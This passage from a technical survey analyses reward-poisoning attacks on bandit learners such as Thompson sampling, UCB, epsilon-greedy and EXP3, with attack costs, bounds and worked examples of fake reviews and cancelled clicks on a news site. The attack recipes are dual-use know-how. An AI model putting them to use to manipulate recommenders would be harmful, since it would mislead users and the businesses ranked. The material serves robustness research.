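Falsifying the rewards of all the arms also shortens the attack. In the earlier example with success rates of 0.9 and 0.8, a strong attacker needs about 19,500 rounds to give the best arm six zeros, because the learner pulls that arm less and less often. A weak attacker using the same tactic would have to corrupt all of those rounds. If every pull of either arm returns 0, the learner pulls both about equally often, and the best arm gets six zeros in only about 12 rounds.

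The attack of Xu and colleagues has three phases.

When every reward is 0, all arms look worthless. If two arms have returned a and b zeros, the learner next pulls the first with probability (b+1)/(a+b+2). It is therefore more likely to pull the arm with fewer zeros, which keeps the two counts nearly equal. Both posteriors become narrow and concentrate near 0.

In this phase, the target returns a reward of 1 and every other arm returns 0. If each arm began the phase with 17 zeros, the target has the highest sample in about 86% of draws after two successes. The target's posterior mean rises toward its true value, while the best arm's posterior hardly changes.

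The attacker now does nothing. The target arm's estimated average is about right, and the arm's unpoisoned rewards match that average. The learner doesn't pull the best arm, so that arm's posterior stays near 0.

Most of the harm comes from the first phase. If honest rewards resumed immediately after it, the first arm to collect a few successes would quickly take over, and the other would stay near 0. The best arm would succeed more often, but the other arm would still take over by chance in somewhat less than half of runs. The second phase removes this dependence on chance. On the news site, a logging fault that lost the first few dozen clicks could have the same effect as the first phase, without any attacker.

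For the Beta form of Thompson sampling with K arms, Xu and colleagues proved that corrupting O(K log T/μ²) rounds, where μ is the target arm's true mean, is enough to make the learner pull the target in all but O(K log T/μ²) rounds, with probability at least 1 − (2K+1)/T. The phases have to be long enough that, for the rest of the run, the target's draws stay above μ/2 and the other arms' draws stay below it. An attacker who doesn't know μ can estimate it during the first phase, using a number of corrupted rounds of the same order.

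The bound becomes useless when the target's mean reward μ is very low. Zeng, Poon and colleagues note that, for the same attack on UCB, an attack cost of order K log T/μ² is no longer small relative to T once μ falls to about √(K log T/T). Ignoring constants, this threshold is a click rate of 1.2% for ten articles and a million visitors. For the Beta form, the bound probably overstates what the attacker needs, since the number of zeros needed per arm grows only like ln T/μ when μ is small.

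### Checking the experiment by hand

The simulation described earlier, with means of 0.9 and 0.8 and 50,000 rounds, used 34 rounds for the opening phase and 66 for promoting the target. The opening's length matches K ln T/μ², which is 2 × 10.8/0.64, or about 34. The 66 rounds gave the target about four successes for each of its 17 zeros, the ratio needed for an average of 0.8.

A typical run shows how the posteriors change. The two arms are played equally often in the opening rounds, and the best arm is then played once in the next 66 rounds.

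| Point in the run | Best arm's posterior | Target's posterior | Chance that the next pull goes to the best arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(1, 1) | 50% |
| After round 34 | Beta(1, 18) | Beta(1, 18) | 50% |
| After round 100 | Beta(1, 19) | Beta(66, 18) | about 1 in 23 billion |

The last figure is larger than the earlier estimate of one in four trillion because that estimate left out the width of the target's posterior. The target's draws still vary after 100 rounds and sometimes fall well below 0.8. With either figure, a learner with 49,900 rounds left will almost certainly not return to the best arm.

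An uneven split of the 34 zeros would not have changed the result. The number given to the best arm has a standard deviation of only 1.7. If that arm had received 14 instead of 17, its chance after round 100 would still have been about 1 in 260 million.

The same 34 and 66 corrupted rounds also defeated UCB, whereas Xu and colleagues used 150 and 150 against ε-greedy. A weak attacker has to corrupt more rounds than a strong one, who needs only six or seven false zeros for these two arms, but 100 corrupted rounds are only 0.2% of the run.

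### A learner that doesn't use averages

If trusting averages is the fault, an algorithm that doesn't use them should do better. Xu and colleagues name EXP3, an algorithm designed for rewards that an adversary may choose freely in every round. One version, called Exp3-IX, appears in *A Complete Characterization of Learnability for Adversarial Noisy Bandits* (2026) and works like this:

1. Give every arm a weight of 1.
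2. Pull an arm at random, with probability p equal to its share of the total weight.
3. Turn the reward r into a loss, 1 − r, and divide the loss by p + γ, where γ is a small constant that prevents extreme values.
4. Multiply the pulled arm's weight by e^(−η × the result), where η sets the speed of learning. Leave the other weights alone, and return to step 2.

*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) notes that EXP3 needs the probability of each pull as well as the reward. Two histories with the same averages and pull counts can therefore lead to different choices, so EXP3 does not meet the first condition for a mean-based algorithm.

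Dividing by p corrects for how rarely the learner pulls an arm. An arm with p = 0.01 gets pulled in about one round in a hundred, but each loss then counts about a hundred times as much. On average, every arm's running total grows by its true loss per round, however often the learner pulls it. Also unlike in Thompson sampling, a neglected arm can recover without being pulled, because each loss on the favoured arm lowers that arm's weight and so raises the probability of pulling each of the others.

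When the same 34 + 66 attack is used on Exp3-IX, the opening phase adds equal losses to both arms on average, and the next 66 rounds leave the best arm about 66 units of loss behind the target. The recommended η for 50,000 rounds is about 0.0037, so the learner still has about a 44% chance of pulling the best arm after round 100. Unpoisoned rewards then close the gap by 0.1 per round on average, so the attack's effect disappears after about 660 rounds.

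Exp3-IX guarantees an expected regret of at most 2√(2KT ln K), which is about 745 for two arms and 50,000 rounds. This bound is for regret measured in the altered rewards, but converting it to true rewards adds at most 76 in this attack. Thompson sampling's regret under the same attack is about 5,000. Without an attack, Thompson sampling has the better guarantee, since the leading term of its regret bound is about 24 for these arms.

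This comparison supports Xu and colleagues' diagnosis for weak attackers, but the diagnosis is a little too broad, because the algorithm of Lykouris and colleagues also compares average rewards. That algorithm keeps separate averages for its two copies, and a weak attacker has little effect on one copy's averages. The danger comes from putting all the rewards into one average per arm and using that average to determine which rewards the learner sees next.

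### When the attacker sees the pull

EXP3's guarantee assumes a weak attacker. As *Fast EXP3 Algorithms* (2025) states, the adversary may know the algorithm and the history but must fix every arm's loss before learning which arm the player will pull.

*Adversarial Bandits with Corruptions* (Yang, Hajiesmaili and colleagues, 2020), published a year before Xu and colleagues defended EXP3, showed that without this condition a strong attacker can make EXP3's regret nearly linear. For any small ε > 0 (unrelated to ε-greedy), a budget of order T^(1/2+2ε) is enough to raise the regret to order T^(1−ε). The paper proves the same for any algorithm that has regret of order √T on two arms and makes no allowance for an attacker.

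The step that protects EXP3 from weak attackers also helps strong ones. As Yang and colleagues explain, a small change to the reward of a rarely pulled arm has a large effect on its estimate. If the arm is pulled with probability p = 0.01, adding 1 to the observed loss adds about 100 to the arm's total. A weak attacker doesn't know when the pull will come and has to make the change in all hundred rounds, so each unit of budget still adds only one unit of error on average. A strong attacker can wait until the arm is pulled and use one unit of budget to add about 100 units of error.

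Ma and Zhou (2023) measured the effect in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits*. The attacker's target arm had a loss of 0.5 in every round, and the better arm had a loss of 0. Without an attack, EXP3 pulled the target in 1.5% of a million rounds. When the attacker raised the loss to 1 every time EXP3 pulled the better arm, EXP3 pulled the target in 98.5% of the rounds. The attacker changed the losses by a total of about 14,500, an average of 0.0145 per round. The average was 0.19 in runs of a thousand rounds, so the attack requires less change per round as the run gets longer.

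In another experiment, the target had the worst possible loss in every round. An attacker then has to improve the target's losses slightly as well, which raised the total change to about 114,000. EXP3 still pulled the target in 92.4% of a million rounds.

Yang and colleagues had proposed a repair that adds a compensating bonus to an arm's reward when the probability of pulling that arm reaches a new low. The learner has to know the attacker's budget to set the size of the bonus. Ma and Zhou attacked this version in the easier problem. It pulled the target in 98.3% of rounds when it assumed a budget of √T, and in 63.2% when it assumed T^0.9, about 251,000. The attacker exceeded the assumed budget both times, so these results don't contradict the guarantee, but they show how much the repair depends on guessing the budget correctly.

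Giving up averages therefore doesn't protect a learner from an attacker who sees the pull, but it forces the attacker to corrupt the rewards far more. In Ma and Zhou's easier problem, a strong attacker could drive Thompson sampling away from the better arm for a million rounds with about 20 false zeros, because each one doubles the expected wait for the next pull of that arm. Against EXP3, the attacker used 14,500. Thompson sampling's reliance on averages and pull counts explains why so little corruption is enough to poison it, but it can't be why a strong attacker succeeds at all.

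A learner can resist even a strong attacker while relying on averages. Wang and colleagues argue that randomization of the kind EXP3 uses fails once the attacker sees which arm was pulled, but they also showed that another algorithm from Lykouris and colleagues, designed for weak attackers, withstands strong ones. It compares the arms' averages and discards an arm only when its average trails by a wide margin. If the attacker can change rewards by at most C in total, the margin for an arm with N pulls includes a term proportional to C/N, the most the attacker can have shifted its average. If the learner knows C, the attack adds regret of order KC at most, however long the run. Standard Thompson sampling uses the same averages but makes no allowance for this error.

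## The view that every low-regret learner is exposed

A strong attacker can defeat EXP3 as well as Thompson sampling, although EXP3 doesn't rely on averages. Some researchers therefore attribute the vulnerability to low regret, which both algorithms have. A low-regret learner soon settles on whichever arm its rewards favor. An attacker who controls the rewards can decide which arm that is, and then needs to make few further changes because the learner rarely pulls the others.

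### A false problem with a different best arm

Jun and colleagues set out this argument in 2018 with what they called the oracle attack, in which the attacker knows every arm's true mean. The attacker leaves the target arm's rewards alone. Whenever the learner pulls another arm i, the attacker lowers its reward by

max(μᵢ − μ + ε, 0),

where μ is the target's mean and ε is a small margin. The attack then works as follows:

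1. Every arm still has a fixed mean and independent rewards, so the learner sees exactly what an honest problem would produce, except that in this problem the target is best.
2. The learner's regret guarantee applies to the false problem. If that regret is of order log T, the learner pulls the other arms only about log T times, since each such pull adds at least ε to it.
3. The learner therefore pulls the target in all the remaining rounds.
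4. The attacker pays only when the learner pulls another arm, so the total cost is also of order log T.

Suppose the attacker on the news site wants article B, which has a click rate of 0.4, to displace article A, which has a click rate of 0.6. Cancelling each click on A with a fixed probability makes A look exactly like an article with a lower click rate. The leading term of Agrawal and Goyal's regret bound then gives an estimate of how often Thompson sampling would show A in a million rounds.

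| A's click rate after the attack | Showings of A | Clicks cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 640 | 192 |
| 0.2 | 151 | 60 |
| 0.1 | 61 | 31 |
| 0 | 27 | 16 |

The biggest lie is the cheapest overall, because the learner needs fewer showings to tell the two articles apart.

Ma and Zhou's attack on EXP3 fits the argument closely. It reversed the order of the two arms but left the gap between them unchanged, so EXP3 pulled the arm that now looked worse about as rarely as it had pulled the truly worse arm before. The attacker changed rewards only on those few pulls.

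A more sophisticated algorithm can't avoid this vulnerability by analyzing the rewards more carefully. Suppose a learner resisted the attack in the second row of the table by continuing to show A often. On a site with no attack, where A really had a click rate of 0.2, the learner would receive the same rewards and show A just as often, so its regret would be high. The learner could distinguish the two sites only by using information from outside the reward records.

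The argument depends on a strong attacker, since a weak one can't wait until the learner pulls A before deciding whether to corrupt the reward. Liu and Shroff say this is why they reached the opposite conclusion from Lykouris and colleagues, who were able to design a robust algorithm.

### Attacks that need no inside knowledge

Real attackers seldom know the true means. Jun and colleagues first considered subtracting the same amount from every reward of every non-target arm. This works only if the amount exceeds the largest gap between the target and a better arm. If it is too small, another arm still has the highest mean reward, and the learner mostly pulls that arm.

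They then designed attacks on UCB and ε-greedy that estimate the arms' mean rewards as they run. (This version of ε-greedy explores at random with a probability that falls like 1/t in round t.) In a simulation of ten million rounds, UCB under attack pulled the target arm in all but two rounds. Without the attack, it pulled that arm 156 times.

Both attacks were tailored to the algorithm. A year later, Liu and Shroff gave one that works without knowing which algorithm the learner uses. Their attacker sees each reward before changing it and so can keep honest averages. With K arms and a noise level of σ, the average of n honest rewards lies within

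β(n) = σ√((2/n) ln(π²Kn²/3δ))

of the true mean, for all arms and all rounds at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. For two arms, σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is 0.31 after one reward and 0.05 after a hundred. When the learner pulls a non-target arm, the attacker takes the amount by which that arm's honest average exceeds the target's, adds the two error margins β, and subtracts the result from the reward. The reduction is then almost certainly larger than the true gap.

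Liu and Shroff proved that this attack makes any learner with regret of order log T pull the target arm in all but a vanishing share of rounds, again with a total change to the rewards of order log T. The attacker needs to know only the noise level. The false problem drifts a little because the reductions shrink as the estimates improve. A large constant reduction would keep it fixed but require a larger total change.

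When rewards are clicks, the attacker doesn't need the estimates. Cancelling every click on every article except B makes B look best to the learner, as long as B's own click rate is above zero.

Zeng, He and colleagues object that such an attacker is unrealistic. An attacker can't overwrite the ratings that thousands of real customers submit to a restaurant app, but could register fake accounts and post invented reviews. Their results suggest that low regret is still a weakness when the attacker can only add fake data. They consider algorithms that pull an arm only a limited number of times while its average stays below the highest one, a class that includes UCB, Thompson sampling and ε-greedy. If an arm has N honest records and the learner will add at most M more, the attacker needs enough fake zeros to outweigh N + M honest rewards. For articles A and B, this takes about one fake zero for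 every two honest records of A, plus an allowance for chance. If N + M grows more slowly than T, so does the number of fakes.

### How regret sets the attacker's budget

An attack of order log T requires a learner whose regret is of order log T. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) proves a result that also covers algorithms such as EXP3, which have only a √T guarantee. In its setting, d numbers describe each option, and the option's mean reward is a weighted sum of those numbers with unknown weights. If an algorithm's expected regret without an attack is at most R on every problem, then some attack with a budget of order R/d makes its regret grow in proportion to T. Zuo restates this for ordinary bandits, with a budget of order R.

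A two-arm example shows why the budget an attacker needs depends on R. Suppose arm A always gives a reward of 1 and arm B always gives 0.5, and the attacker changes every reward from A to 0. In the false problem, each pull of A adds 0.5 to the regret, so the learner pulls A at most 2R times on average. The attack therefore uses at most 2R of budget on average, and a budget of 4R is enough to complete it with probability at least one half. When the attack is completed, the learner loses 0.5 in each of at least T − 4R rounds. The expected true regret is therefore at least (T − 4R)/4, which is linear in T whenever R grows more slowly than T.

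In this theorem, R is a regret bound for the hardest problem, and in the setting of He and colleagues no algorithm can achieve a bound below order d√T. The smallest budget the theorem can give is therefore of order √T, or about 1,000 for a million rounds if we ignore constants. An attacker needs far less against Thompson sampling. Its regret grows only like ln T when the gap between two arms is fixed, and 16 cancelled clicks were enough in the last row of the table.

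The theorem also means that a learner can withstand a larger attack budget by accepting more regret when nobody attacks. He and colleagues point out that an algorithm whose regret grows like T^0.75 may keep its regret below linear under attacks that would defeat a √T algorithm. They also designed an algorithm that reaches the theorem's limit. If it is allowed regret R when there is no attack, it withstands any budget up to about R/d.

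Low regret explains less about what happens after the attack stops. The general attack continues for the whole run, because it has to falsify every later reward from the non-target arms. In the simulation by Xu, Bhuvesh and Abernethy, Thompson sampling stayed with the worse arm for the rest of the run after the 100 corrupted rounds, whereas EXP3 would soon recover. Both algorithms have low regret, so the difference must come from how they use old rewards.

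### Poisoning one night's records

Large sites often update their algorithms in batches. In Liu and Shroff's example, a news site collects clicks all day and updates at night. The attacker changes the stored rewards just before the update so that the learner will next choose the target with probability at least 1 − δ. Liu and Shroff measure the size of the attack as the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

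Thompson sampling looked harder to attack in this way than UCB or ε-greedy, because the exact probability that the target has the highest draw is an integral with no simple formula. Liu and Shroff avoided the integral with a union bound: the chance that at least one other arm beats the target is at most the sum of the separate chances. Let x̄ₐ be arm a's average after the poisoning, nₐ its number of pulls, and x̄ and n the same quantities for the target. Then

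P(next choice is not the target) ≤ Σₐ Φ((x̄ₐ − x̄)/(σ√(1/nₐ + 1/n))).

This is the standard form, in which each arm's draw has mean x̄ₐ and variance σ²/nₐ. The paper prints the mean as x̄ₐ/σ², which turns σ into σ³ in the bound. With σ = 0.1, a lead a hundred times smaller would satisfy the printed bound.

The attacker looks for the smallest changes that keep the sum at or below δ and leave no arm's average above the target's. Because Φ is convex for negative values, the allowed changes form a convex set, and standard software can find the smallest changes in it. These are slightly larger than necessary because the union bound overstates the other arms' chances.

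Liu and Shroff tested the attacks on five arms over 1,000 rounds, with σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, and repeated the test 1,000 times. The target arm's mean reward was 0, and they drew the other arms' means at random between 0 and 1. Every attack succeeded. The changes came to less than 5% of the norm of the original rewards for Thompson sampling, compared with 10% for ε-greedy and 2% for UCB.

These low percentages come from raising the target's rewards, the opposite of what the online attack does. Suppose Thompson sampling has pulled the target once, with a reward of 0, and has spent nearly all the other rounds on an arm with a mean of 0.8. Raising the target's single reward to about 0.97 gives it a 95% chance of being chosen next. That change is about 4% of the norm, or about 3% with the printed bound. Lowering a thousand of the best arm's rewards by the same amount each would be a change larger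 than the norm itself. But the effect of raising the target's reward soon wears off, because the next unaltered reward of about 0 cuts the target's average in half.

UCB takes the least corruption to attack here because its bonus for a rarely pulled arm keeps growing until the learner pulls that arm again, so the target is always close to being chosen. In Thompson sampling, a rarely pulled target has a wide posterior, which makes it harder for the attacker to be nearly certain which arm the learner will choose next.

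### Why a cost of √log T is enough

If there is no limit on how much the attacker can change a single reward, the online attack can require less total change to the rewards than the general argument suggests. Jun and colleagues found that an attacker who knows T in advance can succeed against UCB with a total change of only about √log T. They left open whether an attacker who doesn't know T can do the same, and they did not study Thompson sampling. The 2024 version of Zuo's paper settles both questions.

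After the nth pull of a non-target arm, Zuo's attacker lowers the reward until the arm's average lies below the target's by

2β(m) + 4eⁿ + √(8 ln(π²K/3δ)),

where m is the target's number of pulls. The first term allows for error in the target's average. The other two have to exceed any lucky draw that could bring the arm back. By round t, the largest deviation that the attacker has to expect from a draw is roughly 2√(ln t), and 4eⁿ is more than enough to cover two such deviations once n reaches ½ ln ln t. The learner therefore pulls each non-target arm at most ½ ln ln T times, rounded up.

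This number is two for a million rounds and still two for a trillion, and a third pull becomes possible only after about 5 × 10²³ rounds. The attacker doesn't need to know T, because each further pull multiplies the middle term by e. The total attack cost is of order √log T, apart from a much smaller factor.

The first margin includes 4e, or about 11, so the attack is impossible when rewards must lie between 0 and 1. For clicks, the total reward corruption required goes back to order log T.

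Zuo's matching lower bound concerns two arms with gap Δ and an attacker who spends at most Δ + 0.1√(ln T). For large enough T, the learner still pulls the better arm in more than a tenth of all rounds, with probability at least 0.81. The proof has two stages:

1. With so small a budget, the better arm's average lies at most 0.1√(ln T) posterior standard deviations below its rival's. Its chance of winning a draw therefore stays above T^(−0.1), and between rounds T/5 and T/2 the learner very probably pulls it at least T^0.8 times.
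2. The false rewards now make up a tiny part of the arm's record. Their effect on its average is at most the budget divided by T^0.8, which is so small that the arm wins more than 40% of the draws in the second half of the run.

The upper and lower bounds grow at the same rate, but their constants differ widely. For a million rounds, 0.1√(ln T) is 0.37, while the attacks in Zuo's simulations changed rewards by a total of 13 or more.

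### Thompson sampling and UCB under the same noise

Zuo simulated the attacks on two arms with normally distributed rewards over a million rounds. The table lists the total changes to the rewards.

| Learner | Noise σ | Gap 0.1 | Gap 1 | Gap 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 0.1 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| UCB | 1 | 14.5 | 15.9 | 16.8 |
| UCB | 2 | 30.3 | 30.7 | 31.0 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.1 | 13.0 | 13.9 | 15.0 |
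| Thompson sampling | 1 | 19.0 | 19.7 | 20.6 |
| Thompson sampling | 2 | 23.8 | 25.0 | 26.7 |

The gap has little effect, because the attacker has to cover it only once or twice. In the same simulation with σ = 0.1, the older UCB attack by Jun and colleagues changed rewards by a total of 23.6 for a gap of 0.1 and 247.3 for a gap of 2. The difference suggests that the older attack had to cover the gap about 118 times.

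Noise affects attacks on UCB much more than attacks on Thompson sampling. UCB's bonus after n pulls is 3σ√(ln t/n), and the attacker has to push the arm's average down by more than this bonus. If the attack must last a million rounds, the bonus for an arm pulled once reaches 1.1 when σ = 0.1 and 22 when σ = 2. Zuo's version of Thompson sampling uses a posterior variance of 1/n whatever the noise, so the spread of the draws the attacker must overcome doesn't depend on σ. More noise requires larger reward changes only because the attacker needs wider safety margins for its own estimates.

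At σ = 0.1, Thompson sampling therefore looks about ten times as hard to poison as UCB, but only because its posterior is ten times wider than the noise justifies. With a variance of σ²/n, the estimated size of a single large reduction would fall from about 5.4 to 0.6 for a gap of 0.1. The total change to the rewards needed for an attack would then grow with σ for both algorithms, and it would be about twice as large for UCB, because 3σ√(ln T) is about twice σ√(2 ln T). Liu and Shroff use the narrower posterior, and in their online simulations UCB also required a larger total change than Thompson sampling or ε-greedy, although they attacked all the algorithms with their general method. They attributed the difference to UCB's continued exploration of arms that look bad.

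Making the posterior ten times wider means the attacker's single large reduction must be about ten times the size, but without an attack it also makes the learner pull the worse arm about a hundred times as often before ruling it out.

Thompson sampling is no worse than UCB in principle, since the total reward corruption needed to attack either one grows like √log T. Its random choices don't give it a clear advantage either. In *Learning to Attack* (2026), a neural-network version of Thompson sampling had lower regret under attack than the algorithms it was compared with, but the attacker falsified the information about each situation, not the rewards.

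### What forced exploration costs the attacker

The ε-greedy algorithm is different because the total change to rewards needed to attack it grows like log T, even when each change can be arbitrarily large. If the algorithm explores each arm with probability c/t in round t, it makes about c ln T forced pulls of the best arm over T rounds, however bad that arm looks. The attacker can lower the arm's average with one huge reduction, but each forced pull adds an unaltered reward that dilutes the effect. To keep the average below the target's, the attacker has to remove about Δ per forced pull, or cΔ ln T in total. Zuo proved a lower bound of cΔ ln T/6.

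Thompson sampling and UCB have no such schedule, so an attacker who makes an arm look bad enough also cuts off these honest rewards.

An attack cost of order log T can take a very long time to exceed one of order √log T. With c = 1 and a gap of 0.2, an attacker needs about 2.8 against ε-greedy in a million rounds, ignoring safety margins, compared with about 5.5 against Thompson sampling. The cost for ε-greedy exceeds the cost for Thompson sampling only after more than 10²² rounds. Setting c to 10 would raise the ε-greedy cost to 28 in a million rounds, but even without an attack it would force about 10 ln T pulls of the worse arm, each of which loses 0.2. In this two-arm case, the learner's extra regret equals the attacker's cost. An exploration rate that never fell would make the attack cost grow in proportion to T, but the learner's own regret would grow in proportion to T as well.

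The order also reverses when an attacker can only plant fake records before the learner starts and the target's true mean is close to the lowest possible reward. For this case, Zeng, Poon and colleagues found an attack on ε-greedy with the usual falling exploration rate. Its cost grows like √(TK log T), which is slower than the T^(2/3) growth of their attacks on Thompson sampling and UCB.

Against either learner, the attacker first raises the target's average to a small value ρ. With Thompson sampling, the attacker must then narrow each rival's posterior as well as lower its average, but with ε-greedy only the average matters. If ε-greedy's schedule forces at most M pulls of a rival, about M/ρ false zeros keep the rival's average below ρ, even if every forced pull returns a reward of 1. With one rival, a million rounds and about 14 forced pulls, the smallest attack uses roughly 3,700 false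 rewards for each arm, or about 7,500 in total, compared with the 57,000 calculated earlier for Thompson sampling.

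## The view that Thompson sampling is robust if the best arm is protected

The attacks that do lasting damage on a small budget all include false low rewards for the best arm. But many people who try to fool a recommender are sellers who want better ratings for their own products. Feng, Parkes and Xu (2019) proved in *The Intrinsic Robustness of Stochastic Bandits to Strategic Manipulation* that standard Thompson sampling keeps its regret low if sellers can only raise their own products' ratings.

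### Sellers who can change only their own rewards

In their example, a site such as Yelp recommends one restaurant to each user, and the restaurants are the arms. A restaurant can offer a discount or a free dish so that the customer reports a better experience than the usual service would have earned. Restaurant i has a budget Bᵢ, which limits the sum of the absolute changes it makes to its own rewards. It wants as many pulls as possible and can adapt to its own pulls and rewards, but it can't see or change the other restaurants' results.

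The model gives the best restaurant no budget. Feng and colleagues argue that this simplification is harmless, because any sensible spending by the best restaurant would only win it more pulls, which add nothing to the site's regret.

The theorem covers the normal form of Thompson sampling with a posterior variance of 1/n after n pulls. Whatever strategies the sellers use, the expected regret after T rounds is at most

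Σᵢ max{6Bᵢ, 72σ² ln T/Δᵢ},

plus a term of order ln T/Δᵢ for each arm. The sum runs over the worse arms, and σ is the noise level of the rewards. With fixed gaps, this is of order max{B, K ln T}, where B is the sum of all the budgets. The regret therefore grows more slowly than T whenever B does. UCB and ε-greedy have bounds of the same order.

The theorem's regret bound still holds if, instead of separate sellers, a single attacker controls every arm except the best one and raises or lowers their rewards at will. With the best arm protected, plain Thompson sampling has a better guarantee than the robust algorithm of Gupta, Koren and Talwar has without that protection, since their algorithm can lose an amount of order KB.

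### Why sparing the best arm makes such a difference

The proof follows the same steps as Agrawal and Goyal's proof, described earlier. The step that false zeros break depends only on the best arm's record. That record is uncorrupted here, so the step still holds. If someone raises the best arm's rewards, its draws get higher, so the bound holds in that case too.

The sellers can affect only the step about the worse arm's average, which counts as inflated once it exceeds the arm's true mean by more than a third of the gap. After 6Bᵢ/Δᵢ pulls, the entire budget can shift the average by at most Δᵢ/6, half that amount. Random variation in the rewards would have to make up the rest, which becomes very unlikely as the pulls accumulate.

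The theorem is therefore consistent with the earlier small-budget attacks, which lower the best arm's rewards. An attacker who cannot lower them needs a budget that grows in proportion to T.

At the time, nobody had published an online attack designed for Thompson sampling. Feng and colleagues said it was an open problem whether one existed. Zuo later settled the question with the attack described in the previous section.

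Some details of the theorem need correcting. Its statement has a factor of 72 where the appendix proves 144, but this hardly matters. If one counts only the arm's pulls instead of all the rounds, the bound has no logarithm, and chance adds at most 72σ²/Δ² pulls made while the arm's average is inflated.

A more serious problem is that the theorem is stated for any noise level σ, while the algorithm's posterior variance is 1/n whatever σ is. If σ is above 1, the posterior is narrower than the noise justifies, and unlucky honest rewards can have the same effect as an attack. Suppose σ is 2, the gap is 0.1 and the rival's mean is already well known. In about 0.8% of runs, the best arm's first honest reward is so low that the arm's chance of winning the next draw falls below one in a million. Runs like these make the expected regret grow roughly like T^(3/4), so the bound can't hold at this noise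 level even if every seller is honest. Rewards between 0 and 1 have a σ of at most 1/2, so this problem doesn't arise for clicks or for star ratings rescaled to that range.

### What a seller's budget buys

The bound can't be much lower, because a seller can come close to it simply by spending the whole budget on the first pull. With one dishonest seller, this makes the learner's regret at least B/2 minus a term of order ln T/Δ. The corresponding term in the upper bound is 6B, and the earlier simple estimate of about B lies between the two.

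Feng and colleagues proved that a seller's best strategy against UCB is to spend everything at once, whatever the other sellers do. This holds even though the resulting early pulls shrink the arm's uncertainty bonus while its competitors keep theirs. The researchers could not find the best strategy against Thompson sampling, so sellers who act in their own interest might do less harm than the bound permits.

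A site that accepts only rewards between 0 and 1 prevents a single huge false reward, but an attacker can still spread the corruption over many showings. Suppose articles A and B have click rates of 0.6 and 0.4, and B's publisher can turn 1,000 non-clicks on B into clicks. The publisher uses these up after about 1,667 showings of B. B's average then falls, reaching 0.6 after about 5,000 showings in total. By then, the site has lost about 1,000 clicks, about as many as the publisher faked.

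Feng and colleagues simulated three arms with means of 5, 8 and 10 and normal noise with σ = 1 over 10,000 rounds. Each of the two worse arms had a manipulation budget of 0, 10 or 100, which it added in full to the reward from its first pull. With the small budgets, ordinary exploration caused most of the regret. With budgets of 100, regret climbed quickly, then almost levelled off once later pulls had corrected the learner's inflated estimates. Thompson sampling did better than UCB and ε-greedy, and the regret of all three rose roughly in line with the total budget. Giving the best arm a budget as well made little difference. Further simulations with rewards between 0 and 1 gave similar results.

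A rough calculation for the budgets of 100 gives about 20 extra pulls of the worst arm and 50 of the middle one, which together reduce the learner's reward by about 200. If an attacker instead lowered the best arm's first reward by about 7, the learner would usually stay with the middle arm for almost the whole run and lose nearly 20,000 in reward.

The guarantee also requires budgets to stay small compared with T. In the model they are fixed in advance, but a real restaurant earns money from each customer and can use some of it to discount the next customer's meal. If every discount raises the rating by a little more than the gap, the restaurant can stay on top indefinitely, and its total spending grows in proportion to its pulls. A restaurant that stays on top through permanently lower prices is a better restaurant, but one that does so through bought reviews is not, because the reviews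 give later customers nothing.

The theorem also fits some honest biases well. A site may pay users to try options they would otherwise ignore, and field experiments have found that people who receive such incentives tend to give higher ratings. This may raise the best arm's ratings too, but it doesn't lower any arm's ratings. Feng and colleagues point out that other researchers have used their result to show that bandit algorithms tolerate this bias.

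### Fake records for any arm

To rely on the theorem, a site's operators have to protect more than one arm. They don't know which arm is best, so they must prevent anyone from lowering the rewards of any arm that might be best.

The fake reviews studied by Zeng, He and colleagues make it difficult to protect the best arm, because the attacker can invent reviews for any arm, including a competitor's. Each fake record pairs an arm with a reward within the valid range.

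Suppose article A has 60 clicks from 100 showings, article B has a well-established click rate of 0.4, and an attacker adds fake showings of A without clicks. If Thompson sampling draws from a normal distribution with variance 1/n, where n is the number of showings, A's chances of being chosen change as follows.

| Fake non-clicks for A | A's average | Chance that A wins the next draw | Expected rounds until A's next showing |
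|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 98% | 1 |
| 50 | 0.40 | 50% | 2 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 7.9% | 13 |
| 150 | 0.24 | 0.57% | 175 |
| 200 | 0.20 | 0.027% | 3,800 |
| 250 | 0.17 | 0.00095% | 105,000 |
| 300 | 0.15 | 0.00003% | 3.5 million |

About 280 fake records reduce A's chance to one in a million. In the Beta form, whose posterior is narrower, about 140 are enough. Some of the fakes can include clicks. Zeng, He and colleagues note that a mixture of good and bad reviews looks more natural and works as long as its average is low enough. If one fake showing in ten includes a click, the attacker needs about 430 records instead of 280.

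The table also shows why the model of Feng and colleagues depends more on the tactics available to sellers than on their goals. Their sellers try to get as many pulls as possible. If B's publisher uses 280 fake records to praise B, B stays ahead of A for about 560 genuine showings. If the publisher uses them to sabotage A, B gets nearly all of the remaining million showings. A seller who wanted the most pulls and could use either tactic would choose sabotage.

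This advantage shrinks when many arms are better than the seller's own. Removing A helps B little if an article with a click rate of 0.5 then takes the lead, so B's publisher would have to suppress that article too. Zeng, Poon and colleagues similarly point out that praising a product in reviews helps it against every competitor, while attacking a competitor removes only one of many.

### How long the suppression lasts

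A lemma by Zeng, He and colleagues gives an exact condition for the long suppression described earlier. The attacker chooses a number δ₀. Suppose an arm has N records, genuine and fake together, and the target has m. If the arm's average lies below the target's by at least

2β(m) + √(2 ln(π²K/3δ) + 4Nδ₀²) × (1/√N + 1/√m),

then with probability at least 1 − 2δ the learner does not pull the arm again before about round e^(Nδ₀²). The term with β(m), the same error margin as in Liu and Shroff's attack, allows for error in the target's average. The rest allows for unlucky draws from both arms.

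The length of the suppression grows exponentially with N, so every 1/δ₀² additional records multiply it by e. To suppress an arm for T rounds, the attacker needs about ln T/δ₀² records of that arm. A larger δ₀ reduces this number but requires a wider gap between the averages, which must always exceed 2δ₀.

The attack waits until each non-target arm has ln T/δ₀² genuine records, then adds fake records with the lowest valid reward until that arm's average is low enough. According to the theorem, Thompson sampling then pulls the target arm in all but about K log T/δ₀² rounds, and the number of fake records is of the same order.

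These guarantees are less practical than they sound, because the theorem assumes that the lowest valid reward is more than 2√(ln T) below the target's mean. For a million rounds, that is 7.4. Clicks have a range of 1 and one-to-five-star ratings a range of 4, so neither can meet the condition, though rewards such as money might. The assumption is this strong because the proof allows for a target with only one record when the attack begins.

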